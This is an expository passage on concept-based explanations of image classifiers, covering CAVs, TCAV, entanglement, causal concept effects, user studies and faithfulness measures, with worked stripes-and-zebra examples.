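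Concepts that exclude each other can also be entangled. Each object in Elements has only one color, and the CAV for "red" often pointed partly away from those for "green" and "blue", so it meant something like "red, and not green or blue".

Training a model on concept labels doesn't necessarily teach it to tell the concepts apart. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models*, Heidemann (2023) studied correlated labels in datasets of birds, traffic signs and synthetic 3D shapes. A model is more likely to confuse two concepts when they are highly correlated. Simple changes to training, such as giving some errors more weight, showed promise as a remedy.

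### Stripes on the left

A CAV for a convolutional layer has a separate weight for each channel at each position, so it can depend on where stripes appear. To test this, Nicolson and colleagues made probe sets with stripes only on the left or only on the right. They then calculated the length of the part of the CAV for each position, which they call the *spatial norm*. For example, if a layer has two positions with two channels each, the CAV (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) has a spatial norm of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so nothing on the right can affect its TCAV score.

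The CAV's spatial norms depended on where the stripes appeared in the probe images. With stripes on the left, the norms were high on the left and near zero elsewhere. The same pattern appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs when the stripes were in the middle or at the edges. When the stripes could be anywhere, the norms were even on average, although a single CAV could still have higher norms at some positions.

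Photographers tend to center zebras in the picture, so someone who collects zebra photographs as examples of stripes could easily end up with a CAV for "stripes in the middle".

Testing position can also be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", "striped left" had high TCAV scores, while "striped right" often scored no differently from random directions. This result is correct, and a CAV for "striped" in general could not have shown it.

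### High accuracy, conflicting scores

Nicolson and colleagues fitted CAVs for "striped" in several layers of the ResNet-50. All of them were more than 96% accurate, but their TCAV scores differed. In a late layer, stripes seemed to make "tiger" and "leopard" more likely, while in earlier layers the network seemed insensitive to stripes for the same classes. Leopards have spots, so the direction in the late layer may represent something broader, such as a patterned coat.

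In Elements, tests on two layers led to opposite conclusions about the effect of the shape "cross" on the class "solid red squares", although the CAVs for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer.

There is a mathematical reason why CAVs from different layers don't match. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a of one layer into those of a later one. A step v₁ in the first layer has the same effect as a step v₂ in the later layer if

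f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every input. Suppose f just turns negative numbers into zero, and v₁ is 1. At a = 2, the output rises from 2 to 3, so v₂ would have to be 1. At a = −3, the output stays at 0, so v₂ would have to be 0. No single v₂ works for both. Nicolson and colleagues prove that the equation can hold only if f is a linear function plus one that repeats exactly with each step of v₁, which is very unlikely in a real network.

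This doesn't mean that the scores usually conflict. To measure agreement, they calculated

|2 × (share of layers with a score above that of random CAVs − 0.5)|,

which is 1 if all the layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 if they split evenly. If three of four layers agree, it is 0.5. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the ResNet-50. However, 23% of the results for Elements and 14% of those for the ResNet-50 were at or below 0.5. A researcher who tests only one layer would not know whether theirs was one of these cases.

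### Regular and irregular

Nicolson and colleagues also tested a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Their concepts were 12 signs that doctors look for, such as irregular streaks, and three things that might mislead the network: dark corners, dark borders and rulers in the picture. Each concept had 70 example images.

With random images as negative examples, the CAVs for the medical signs were only 50% to 65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. With images that experts had labeled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60% to 75%. The TCAV scores then looked convincing, because many agreed across layers and irregular signs tended to make the network predict cancer, as they should.

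But the CAVs for opposite signs were often the most alike. "Regular blood vessels" had no positive similarity to any concept except "irregular blood vessels". Nicolson and colleagues suspect this is because both CAVs had the same negative examples. Suppose skin without visible vessels has activations of (0, 0), regular vessels have (3, 1) and irregular ones have (3, −1). Both CAVs then point mostly along the first unit, which responds to vessels of either kind, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. Only the second unit distinguishes regular from irregular vessels, and a relative CAV between the two would point along it. In the real network the similarity was 0.11, so the effect was much weaker than in this example.

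They conclude that nobody should interpret the scores for the medical signs, even if the scores look sensible. The results for rulers were also inconclusive, because one layer gave a positive effect and another a negative one, and the two CAVs were almost equally accurate. The CAV for dark borders depended mainly on the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example images made it more accurate but improved the spatial norms only slightly.

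They advise fitting CAVs in several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and plotting the spatial norms. These checks take little effort and would have caught every problem described here, but they depend on somebody thinking of the right comparison. The similarity between "red" and "triangle", for example, is informative only if someone has made a CAV for each.

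### Pixels far from the concept

Some concept bottleneck models respond partly to the background of an image. Raman and colleagues (2023), cited by Nicolson and colleagues, treat this as a lack of *locality*, meaning that a model predicts a concept from parts of the image far from the relevant object. For example, if every striped animal in the training photographs stands in tall grass, a model can do well on "striped" by detecting grass.

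A CAV that responds only to stripes on the left still responds to stripes, but a predictor that isn't local may respond to something else, such as the grass. Researchers can test locality by changing pixels far from the animal and checking whether the predicted value of "striped" changes. High accuracy on similar photographs can't rule the problem out, because the grass and the stripes appear together there too.

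### Including the person in the definition

All of these problems concern the match between a variable in the machine and a word in someone's vocabulary. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that most research neglects the person's vocabulary. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation, while a patient would find it meaningless. The paper therefore defines the task as learning a representation that a machine and a *specific* person can use to communicate.

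Their mathematical model begins with the factors that produce an image, such as an object's color and shape. The machine turns the image into its own variables, and the person, as an outside observer, has a vocabulary of concepts. *Alignment* is a match between the machine's variables and the person's concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, the variables used to predict the class have to align with the person's concepts. For a method such as TCAV, the concepts it extracts from the network have to align with them.

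Part of alignment is *disentanglement*, which means that each machine variable responds to at most one factor. This depends on how the variables respond when someone changes a factor, so it is possible even when two factors tend to occur together. For example, "red" and "triangle" are correlated in the second version of Elements, but a machine can represent them separately because one can still paint a triangle blue.

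Marconato and colleagues measure failures of disentanglement by fixing one factor and forcing the others to change. Take the entangled direction for "red" from the two-unit example, which gives each object the value

0.6 × triangle + 0.9 × red.

When the color is fixed as "not red" and 40% of the objects are triangles, the average value is 0.24. It rises to 0.6 if we make every object a triangle and falls to 0 if we remove all triangles. The largest change is 0.36, and it is the same when the color is fixed as red. For a disentangled variable, the largest change would be 0.

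Marconato and colleagues add that disentanglement is not enough for interpretability. For example, a variable might depend only on the width of an animal's stripes, but a person would have trouble learning what its values mean if they were 0.2 for narrow stripes, 0.9 for medium ones and 0.1 for wide ones. The researchers connect alignment to a "name transfer game", which is roughly a test of whether a person can attach their own names to the machine's variables. They also show that leakage is a failure of disentanglement, and so of alignment.

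The framework makes "the model has the concept we meant" a more precise claim. It is harder to use with photographs, because it is difficult to change a real zebra's stripes without changing anything else. It also requires knowing which concepts a particular person has, and labels made by strangers may not reveal this.

### How people read a set of examples

*When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) tested how 33 participants interpreted concepts shown as sets of images, using 60 photographs of people near railway tracks. Participants believed that an AI had classified each scene as dangerous or not, but Müller had prepared all the answers and explanations by hand. Each explanation was a set of five image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had seen.

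There were five kinds of explanation. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Kind | Snippets for a person walking on the tracks | Mean rating, all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | people walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalization | people doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | people standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | people walking in various places | 39.9 |
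| Irrelevant | people in similar clothes | 31.9 |

Müller's participants rated generalizations, such as "being on the tracks is dangerous", lower than precise concepts and about the same as wrong actions. They were much more sensitive to errors about where people were in relation to the tracks. Müller had expected generalizations to do as well as precise concepts, because a system that has learned this rule should recognize the danger whether someone is walking or standing.

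Participants also wrote a short label for each concept. They mentioned an action in 56% of their labels for precise concepts, 37% for generalizations and 35% for wrong actions. They left out the action more often when it varied, but about as often when the snippets consistently showed the wrong one, so it isn't clear that they noticed the difference between those two cases.

This is a problem for explanations that rely on examples. Snippets of a zebra, a tiger and a striped shirt identify "stripes" much better than five snippets of zebra hide, but people might trust the varied set less if they react as they did in this study.

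Participants could take the AI's decision into account, so the ratings don't purely measure how people read concepts. Precise concepts received average ratings of around 89 when they agreed with the decision and 37 when they didn't. Most participants probably also had no special knowledge of railways, and a train driver might care more about what a person on the tracks is doing.

### How many concepts people can handle

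Ramaswamy and colleagues tested explanations of different lengths on 125 people recruited online. Participants in three groups saw photographs of scenes with a list of concepts, marked which concepts were present, and guessed which of four classes the model had chosen. A fourth group saw ten example photographs for each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognized | Median time per photograph | Correct guesses |
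|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

In the concept groups, each participant's guess was the class that scored highest based on the concepts they had marked. The researchers used only photographs for which marking every concept correctly would give the right class. Participants therefore got more than a third of the answers wrong because of their mistakes about concepts.

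With 25 people in most groups and large differences between individuals, the gap between 60.0% and 64.8% could easily be due to chance. The study does not show that concepts are better than examples for predicting a model's answer, and the concepts took longer to use.

When people chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and could see how many predictions each explained correctly, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 concepts, far fewer than the 112 in the standard bird model or the 1,197 in *Network Dissection*. This limit comes mainly from people's preferences, because nobody in the study had to work with 64 concepts and participants' guesses were no worse with 32 than with 16.

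Even participants with only eight concepts to check missed more than a quarter of those that the dataset marked as present. They may have overlooked things, or they may have used words such as "bedclothes" differently from the people who labeled the images. The study can't show which. If they used the words differently, the dataset's labels would not match what the participants meant, even if every label was correct by the labelers' own standards.

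## Does a concept score show that the model used the concept?

Suppose a set of example pictures does fix what people mean by "striped", and a CAV made from those pictures picks out striped photographs and nothing else. Someone who then hears that stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" predictions could take this in three ways:

- Readability: the activations contain enough information to tell whether a photograph shows stripes.
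- Sensitivity: the "zebra" score rises when the activations move slightly along the direction for stripes.
- Effect: the prediction would change if the animal had no stripes and everything else in the picture stayed the same.

Most people who ask for an explanation probably want to know whether the concept affected the model's output. A linear classifier's accuracy is evidence that the concept can be read from the model's activations, and a TCAV score is evidence that the output is sensitive to changes along the concept's direction in those activations, but both can be true of a concept that has no effect on the output.

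A concept can also affect the model's output even when its TCAV score is 0. Suppose the "zebra" score rises with the amount of striping until half the animal is striped, then levels off. Every zebra is past that point, so a small step along the concept direction doesn't change the "zebra" score, and the TCAV score is 0. But a zebra with a plain coat would get a much lower "zebra" score.

### The caption experiment

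Kim and colleagues checked TCAV scores in a case where they could find out what a network relied on in another way. Their training set had three classes (zebra, cab and cucumber), and each picture had a caption written at the bottom. A noise level p set the chance that the caption was a random word, such as "rabbit", instead of the class name. This chance was zero at p = 0, so every picture of a cab was captioned "cab", and it rose to 30% at p = 0.3.

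They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, so they tested all four on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had been relying mainly on the picture, and if it dropped, on the caption. For TCAV, they made an image CAV for each class from its pictures, and a caption CAV from captioned pictures in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the caption.

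For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every noise level, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, networks trained with noisier captions did better when tested without captions and had higher TCAV scores for the picture. The paper doesn't report this comparison for zebras.

This is decent evidence that TCAV can track what a network relies on, but the setting was favorable. Shuffling the pixels around a caption removes everything that normally appears with it, so the caption CAV was unlikely to capture cabs as well. Stripes are much harder to separate from the animals that have them. The test without captions is also only approximate, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because a network that does well without them may still use them when they are present.

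They then asked 50 people to judge the same thing from heat maps. Each person worked with one network, trained at either 0% or 100% noise, and did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of heat map. In each task, participants saw four pictures with their heat maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

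People using the heat maps identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or rated the wrong one higher. For example, they thought the caption mattered more for cabs at 0% noise. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. Whenever one kind of heat map led to the right answer, the other kind did not.

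The study shows that these heat maps failed to help people make a simple choice between two concepts. Nobody in the study saw a TCAV score, so we can't conclude that people would have done better with one.

### When grass comes with stripes

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 if a photograph shows stripes and 0 if it doesn't, and the second does the same for savanna grass. The classifier computes its "zebra" score as 4 × the second unit, so stripes don't affect the score. In the probe set, 80% of the striped photographs show grass, because many are of zebras, compared with 20% of the unstriped ones.

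The average activations are (1, 0.8) for striped photographs and (0, 0.2) for unstriped ones. Subtracting them gives the direction (1, 0.6).

| Claim about stripes | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Accept a photograph if unit 1 + 0.6 × unit 2 is above 0.8 | Every photograph sorted correctly |
| Sensitivity | Gradient (0, 4) times direction (1, 0.6) | 2.4 for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1 |
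| Effect | Paint over the stripes and leave the grass | The "zebra" score doesn't change |

The CAV detects stripes perfectly and gets the highest possible TCAV score, but the classifier does not use stripes. The sensitivity comes entirely from the 0.6, which arises because grass and stripes appear together in the probe set (the entanglement problem again).

As with the red triangles, a better probe set would fix this, but someone has to suspect the grass first.

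### Changing one concept and keeping the rest

The obvious remedy is to change the stripes and see what happens. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this into a definition. (Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, is one of the authors.) For a concept C, a classifier f and an image I,

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

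E stands for an average over images. The notation do(C = 1) comes from the theory of causation and means adding the concept to an image rather than selecting images that already have it. In the grass example, striped photographs have an average "zebra" score of 3.2 and unstriped ones 0.8, a gap of 2.4. But adding or removing stripes doesn't change the grass, so the causal concept effect is 0.

Goyal and colleagues tested this with a network that classified pictures of a single colored bar as horizontal or vertical. When red and green were equally common in both classes, color had a causal effect of zero, and TCAV also rated it unimportant. Then they made 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. The network still learned to ignore color and gave the same answer when they recolored a bar, so the causal effect was still zero. But the TCAV score for color was now 1.0.

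Goyal and colleagues could measure the effect exactly because they drew the bars themselves. This is much harder with photographs. To test whether a classifier for doctors responds to gender, one would ideally replace every male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. Goyal and colleagues approximate such changes by training an image generator on the classifier's own training data and using it to produce pairs of pictures that differ in one concept. However, the generator can learn the same correlations as the classifier, and might draw grass every time it draws stripes. They expect their method to reduce this problem but not remove it.

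An average can also hide an effect. In the two-pixel stripe model, making the first pixel white raises the output as often as it lowers it, so the concept "the first pixel is white" has a causal concept effect of 0. TCAV had the same problem with this model. Reporting the effect on each image as well as the average would reveal the effect.

### How often would adding the concept be enough?

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, use a different summary, the *probability of sufficiency*. For stripes, this is the chance that adding stripes to a photograph would make the classifier call it a zebra, counting only photographs that have no stripes and that the classifier doesn't already call zebras.

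Besides the classifier, the method needs an image generator that turns concepts into pictures and a causal model of how the concepts affect each other. It needs the causal model because changing one concept can change others, so if a young person were old, they would also be more likely to have gray hair and glasses. For one woman whom a classifier had called young, the method gave a 12.1% chance that the classifier would call her old if she were old. When her age changed but her hair color and glasses stayed the same, the chance was 0%.

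Bjøru and colleagues tested whether changing a concept, such as hair color, would change the predictions of classifiers of celebrity photographs. When one classifier had called a person without gray hair "young", adding gray hair was enough to change the prediction to "old" 31.8% of the time. The figure was 58.0% for men and 18.1% for women. Adding glasses was enough only 0.2% of the time.

For a classifier that labels faces as attractive or not, they compared the results with TCAV scores. All of these faces had started out as "not attractive":

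| Change | Sufficiency, women | Sufficiency, men | TCAV, women | TCAV, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 0.085 | 0.214 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Remove a big nose | 0.574 | 0.147 | 0.745 | 0.714 |

A TCAV score of 0.995 and a sufficiency score of 0.034 can be consistent, because TCAV doesn't measure the size of an effect and sufficiency counts only changes large enough to flip the prediction. But this doesn't easily explain why removing arched eyebrows flipped more faces to "attractive" than adding them did. Bjøru and colleagues think TCAV picked up other concepts that often occur with arched eyebrows, which seems plausible.

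Their numbers depend heavily on the image generator. Its pictures of people with gray hair were noticeably worse, and they say this may have contributed to the changed predictions. The generator also treats age as either young or old, so editing another concept can make a person who is nearly old look younger, and that change in apparent age could flip the prediction even if the edited concept had no effect itself. The causal model is also partly guesswork, because they took its structure from the data and used a language model to determine which concept influences which.

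### Which sets of concepts are enough

Testing one concept at a time can fail even with perfect edits. Suppose a photograph shows stripes, a mane and grass, and the classifier answers "zebra" whenever

3 × stripes + 2 × mane + 2 × grass

is at least 3. Removing the stripes leaves a total of 4, so the answer is still "zebra", and one might conclude that stripes don't matter. But stripes on their own also give 3, which is enough.

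*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) looks for sets of concepts instead. An *abductive explanation* is a set that keeps the prediction the same when every other concept is removed. Here, the abductive explanations are {stripes} and {mane, grass}. A *contrastive explanation* is a set whose removal changes the prediction, in this case {stripes, mane} or {stripes, grass}. Both kinds must be minimal, meaning that every concept in the set is needed.

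They remove concepts from the activations rather than the picture. To get a direction for each concept, they feed captions such as "a photo of a taxi" to CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text, and translate between CLIP's activations and the classifier's. One of their three methods of erasing a concept makes the smallest change to the activations that sets the concept's value to zero without changing the other concepts' values.

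With 300 concepts, showing that one of them is enough to guarantee the model's prediction would mean checking all 2²⁹⁹ combinations of the others. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that putting a concept back never turns the model away from its original prediction. Under that assumption, one check with all the other concepts removed is enough. They tested the assumption by putting back up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The model kept its original prediction in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the model and the images, so "guarantee" is too strong a word for the abductive sets. Canizales and colleagues prove that the definition of a contrastive set doesn't need this assumption.

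Some of the results make sense and others are strange. For one network, "taxi" alone was enough to keep the prediction "car" for 86% of the car pictures. For another, which sorted satellite photographs, "modest" alone was enough for 96% of the pictures of annual crops, "memorial" for 90% and "jacket" for 88%. Canizales and colleagues generally treat irrelevant concepts as a sign that a model relies on spurious clues, but it seems more likely that the direction labeled "modest" doesn't mean "modest" in that network. They do mention that poor translation to and from CLIP could explain the odd results for networks of this type. The sets of concepts also changed with the method used to erase concepts.

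### Erasing activations and erasing pixels

Canizales and colleagues also tried removing concepts from the pictures themselves. They started with contrastive sets, which are sets of concepts whose removal from the activations changes the prediction. They then used an image editor to paint over the same concepts. In pictures of ships, for example, the editor replaced the sea and the freight with white. In some versions it put dirt or grass under the ship.

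When Canizales and colleagues removed concepts from pictures, the networks gave 96% of the edited pictures their original class. The removed concepts were still positively present in the activations. A ship on a white background still registered as "sea". The researchers attribute this to the network inferring the sea from the ship.

This is possible, but the same result would appear if the direction for "sea" responded to ships, since captions about the sea often accompany pictures of ships. Erasing "sea" from the activations would then also remove some of the information about the ship, so a changed prediction is to be expected. One could test this by comparing ships on white with other objects on white, and with pictures of empty sea. Either way, a prediction can depend on a concept in the activations even if the concept doesn't need to be visible in the picture. For example, a zebra's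 mane and outline might keep "striped" active after someone has painted over every stripe.

It makes sense to check how a concept's value responds to changes in the image before asking how that value affects the prediction. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) makes this check for retinal photographs by altering regions of the image and recording how the values for concepts such as "lesion" and "blood vessel" change. It compares two systems for detecting the concepts and finds that reliability varies with both the concept and the system.

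In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja raise further problems with tests that delete concepts to see how much a model's performance drops. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, and may damage other concepts. It can also create activations that no real photograph would produce, on which networks behave unpredictably. A changed prediction might then reflect the strange activations more than the missing concept. These objections seem to apply to the erasures by Canizales and colleagues too.

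### Can the explanation reproduce the scores?

Kumar and Ahuja propose an alternative that does not change the activations. If an explanation gives the amount of each concept in a photograph and the importance of each concept to a class, a reader would naturally multiply the two for each concept and add up the results. On this view, an explanation is *faithful* if the sum is close to the class score. They measure the error over all the classes, both in the class scores and in the probabilities that the model computes from them.

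For example, suppose the class scores are 11.2 for "zebra", 7.5 for "horse" and 6.1 for "tiger", and the concepts' contributions add up to 10.2, 8.5 and 6.1. The average absolute error in the scores is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. After softmax, the probability of "zebra" is 97% from the real scores and 83% from the concepts. Half the sum of the absolute differences in probability is 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanation picks the right class but makes the model look much less certain than it is.

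They checked their measure on explanations whose quality they knew. The last layer of a network is already a weighted sum, so its own weights make a perfect explanation. Their probability error rose from 0 for this explanation to 0.862 when they replaced the importances with random numbers, and to 0.883 when they replaced the concepts as well. The measure that Zhang and colleagues used for ICE gave a perfect result even with random importances, because it doesn't use the importances. With one version of Yeh and colleagues' completeness measure, the completely random explanation matched the model's chosen class 97.6% of the time and the perfect one only 9.0%.

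Kumar and Ahuja then tested methods that take concepts from the network, with five concepts for each class of object:

| Method | Right class | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

CRAFT's error is almost the same as that of the random explanation, partly because CRAFT and ICE find the concepts for "zebra" using only pictures of zebras, while the test also applies those concepts to pictures of everything else. Someone who wants to know why the model labeled a particular photograph "zebra" may not care how well the zebra concepts work on pictures of pianos. But someone who wants to know why the model chose "zebra" over "horse" needs the scores for both labels to be roughly right.

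The measure covers only the last layer and, like completeness, doesn't test whether the concepts mean anything to people. It also doesn't apply to TCAV, because TCAV scores, such as the one for "striped", aren't designed to sum to a total.

### Stripes on a horse

The best-known experiment on changing textures gives some reason to expect that stripes do matter. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Standard image classifiers tended to go by the texture and people by the shape. By analogy, such a classifier might well call a horse with a zebra's coat a zebra. But these pictures only show which one a classifier follows when shape and texture conflict. It may still use shape in ordinary photographs, where the two agree.

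To settle the case for a given classifier, one could take photographs of zebras and horses and make four versions of each, with and without stripes and with and without savanna grass. Here is what three simple classifiers would give as the "zebra" score:

| Version | Uses stripes | Uses grass | Needs either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and grass | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Grass only | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Stripes only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
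| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The versions without grass can distinguish the second classifier from the third, but removing only the stripes from an ordinary zebra photograph can't. The test would have to control for mane and body shape in the same way, since they could also substitute for stripes.

The edits need a control, because a classifier can react to changes that nobody would notice. Kim and colleagues made a network classify a picture without a zebra as a zebra, with 99% confidence, by changing the picture invisibly. As a control, the same editor could repaint each zebra's coat with its original stripes. If that lowers the score nearly as much as a plain coat does, the editor is the likely cause of the drop.

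If the plain coat lowers the "zebra" score much more than the repainted one, with and without grass, and adding stripes to horses raises it, then this classifier uses stripes, and the TCAV score no longer matters much. If the "zebra" score stays the same in every version, it is also necessary to check whether the activations still register "striped" after the edit. If they don't, the classifier can detect stripes but doesn't use them for "zebra". If they do, the direction labeled "striped" responds to something else about the animal, and any earlier TCAV score for that direction applied to that other feature rather than to stripes.
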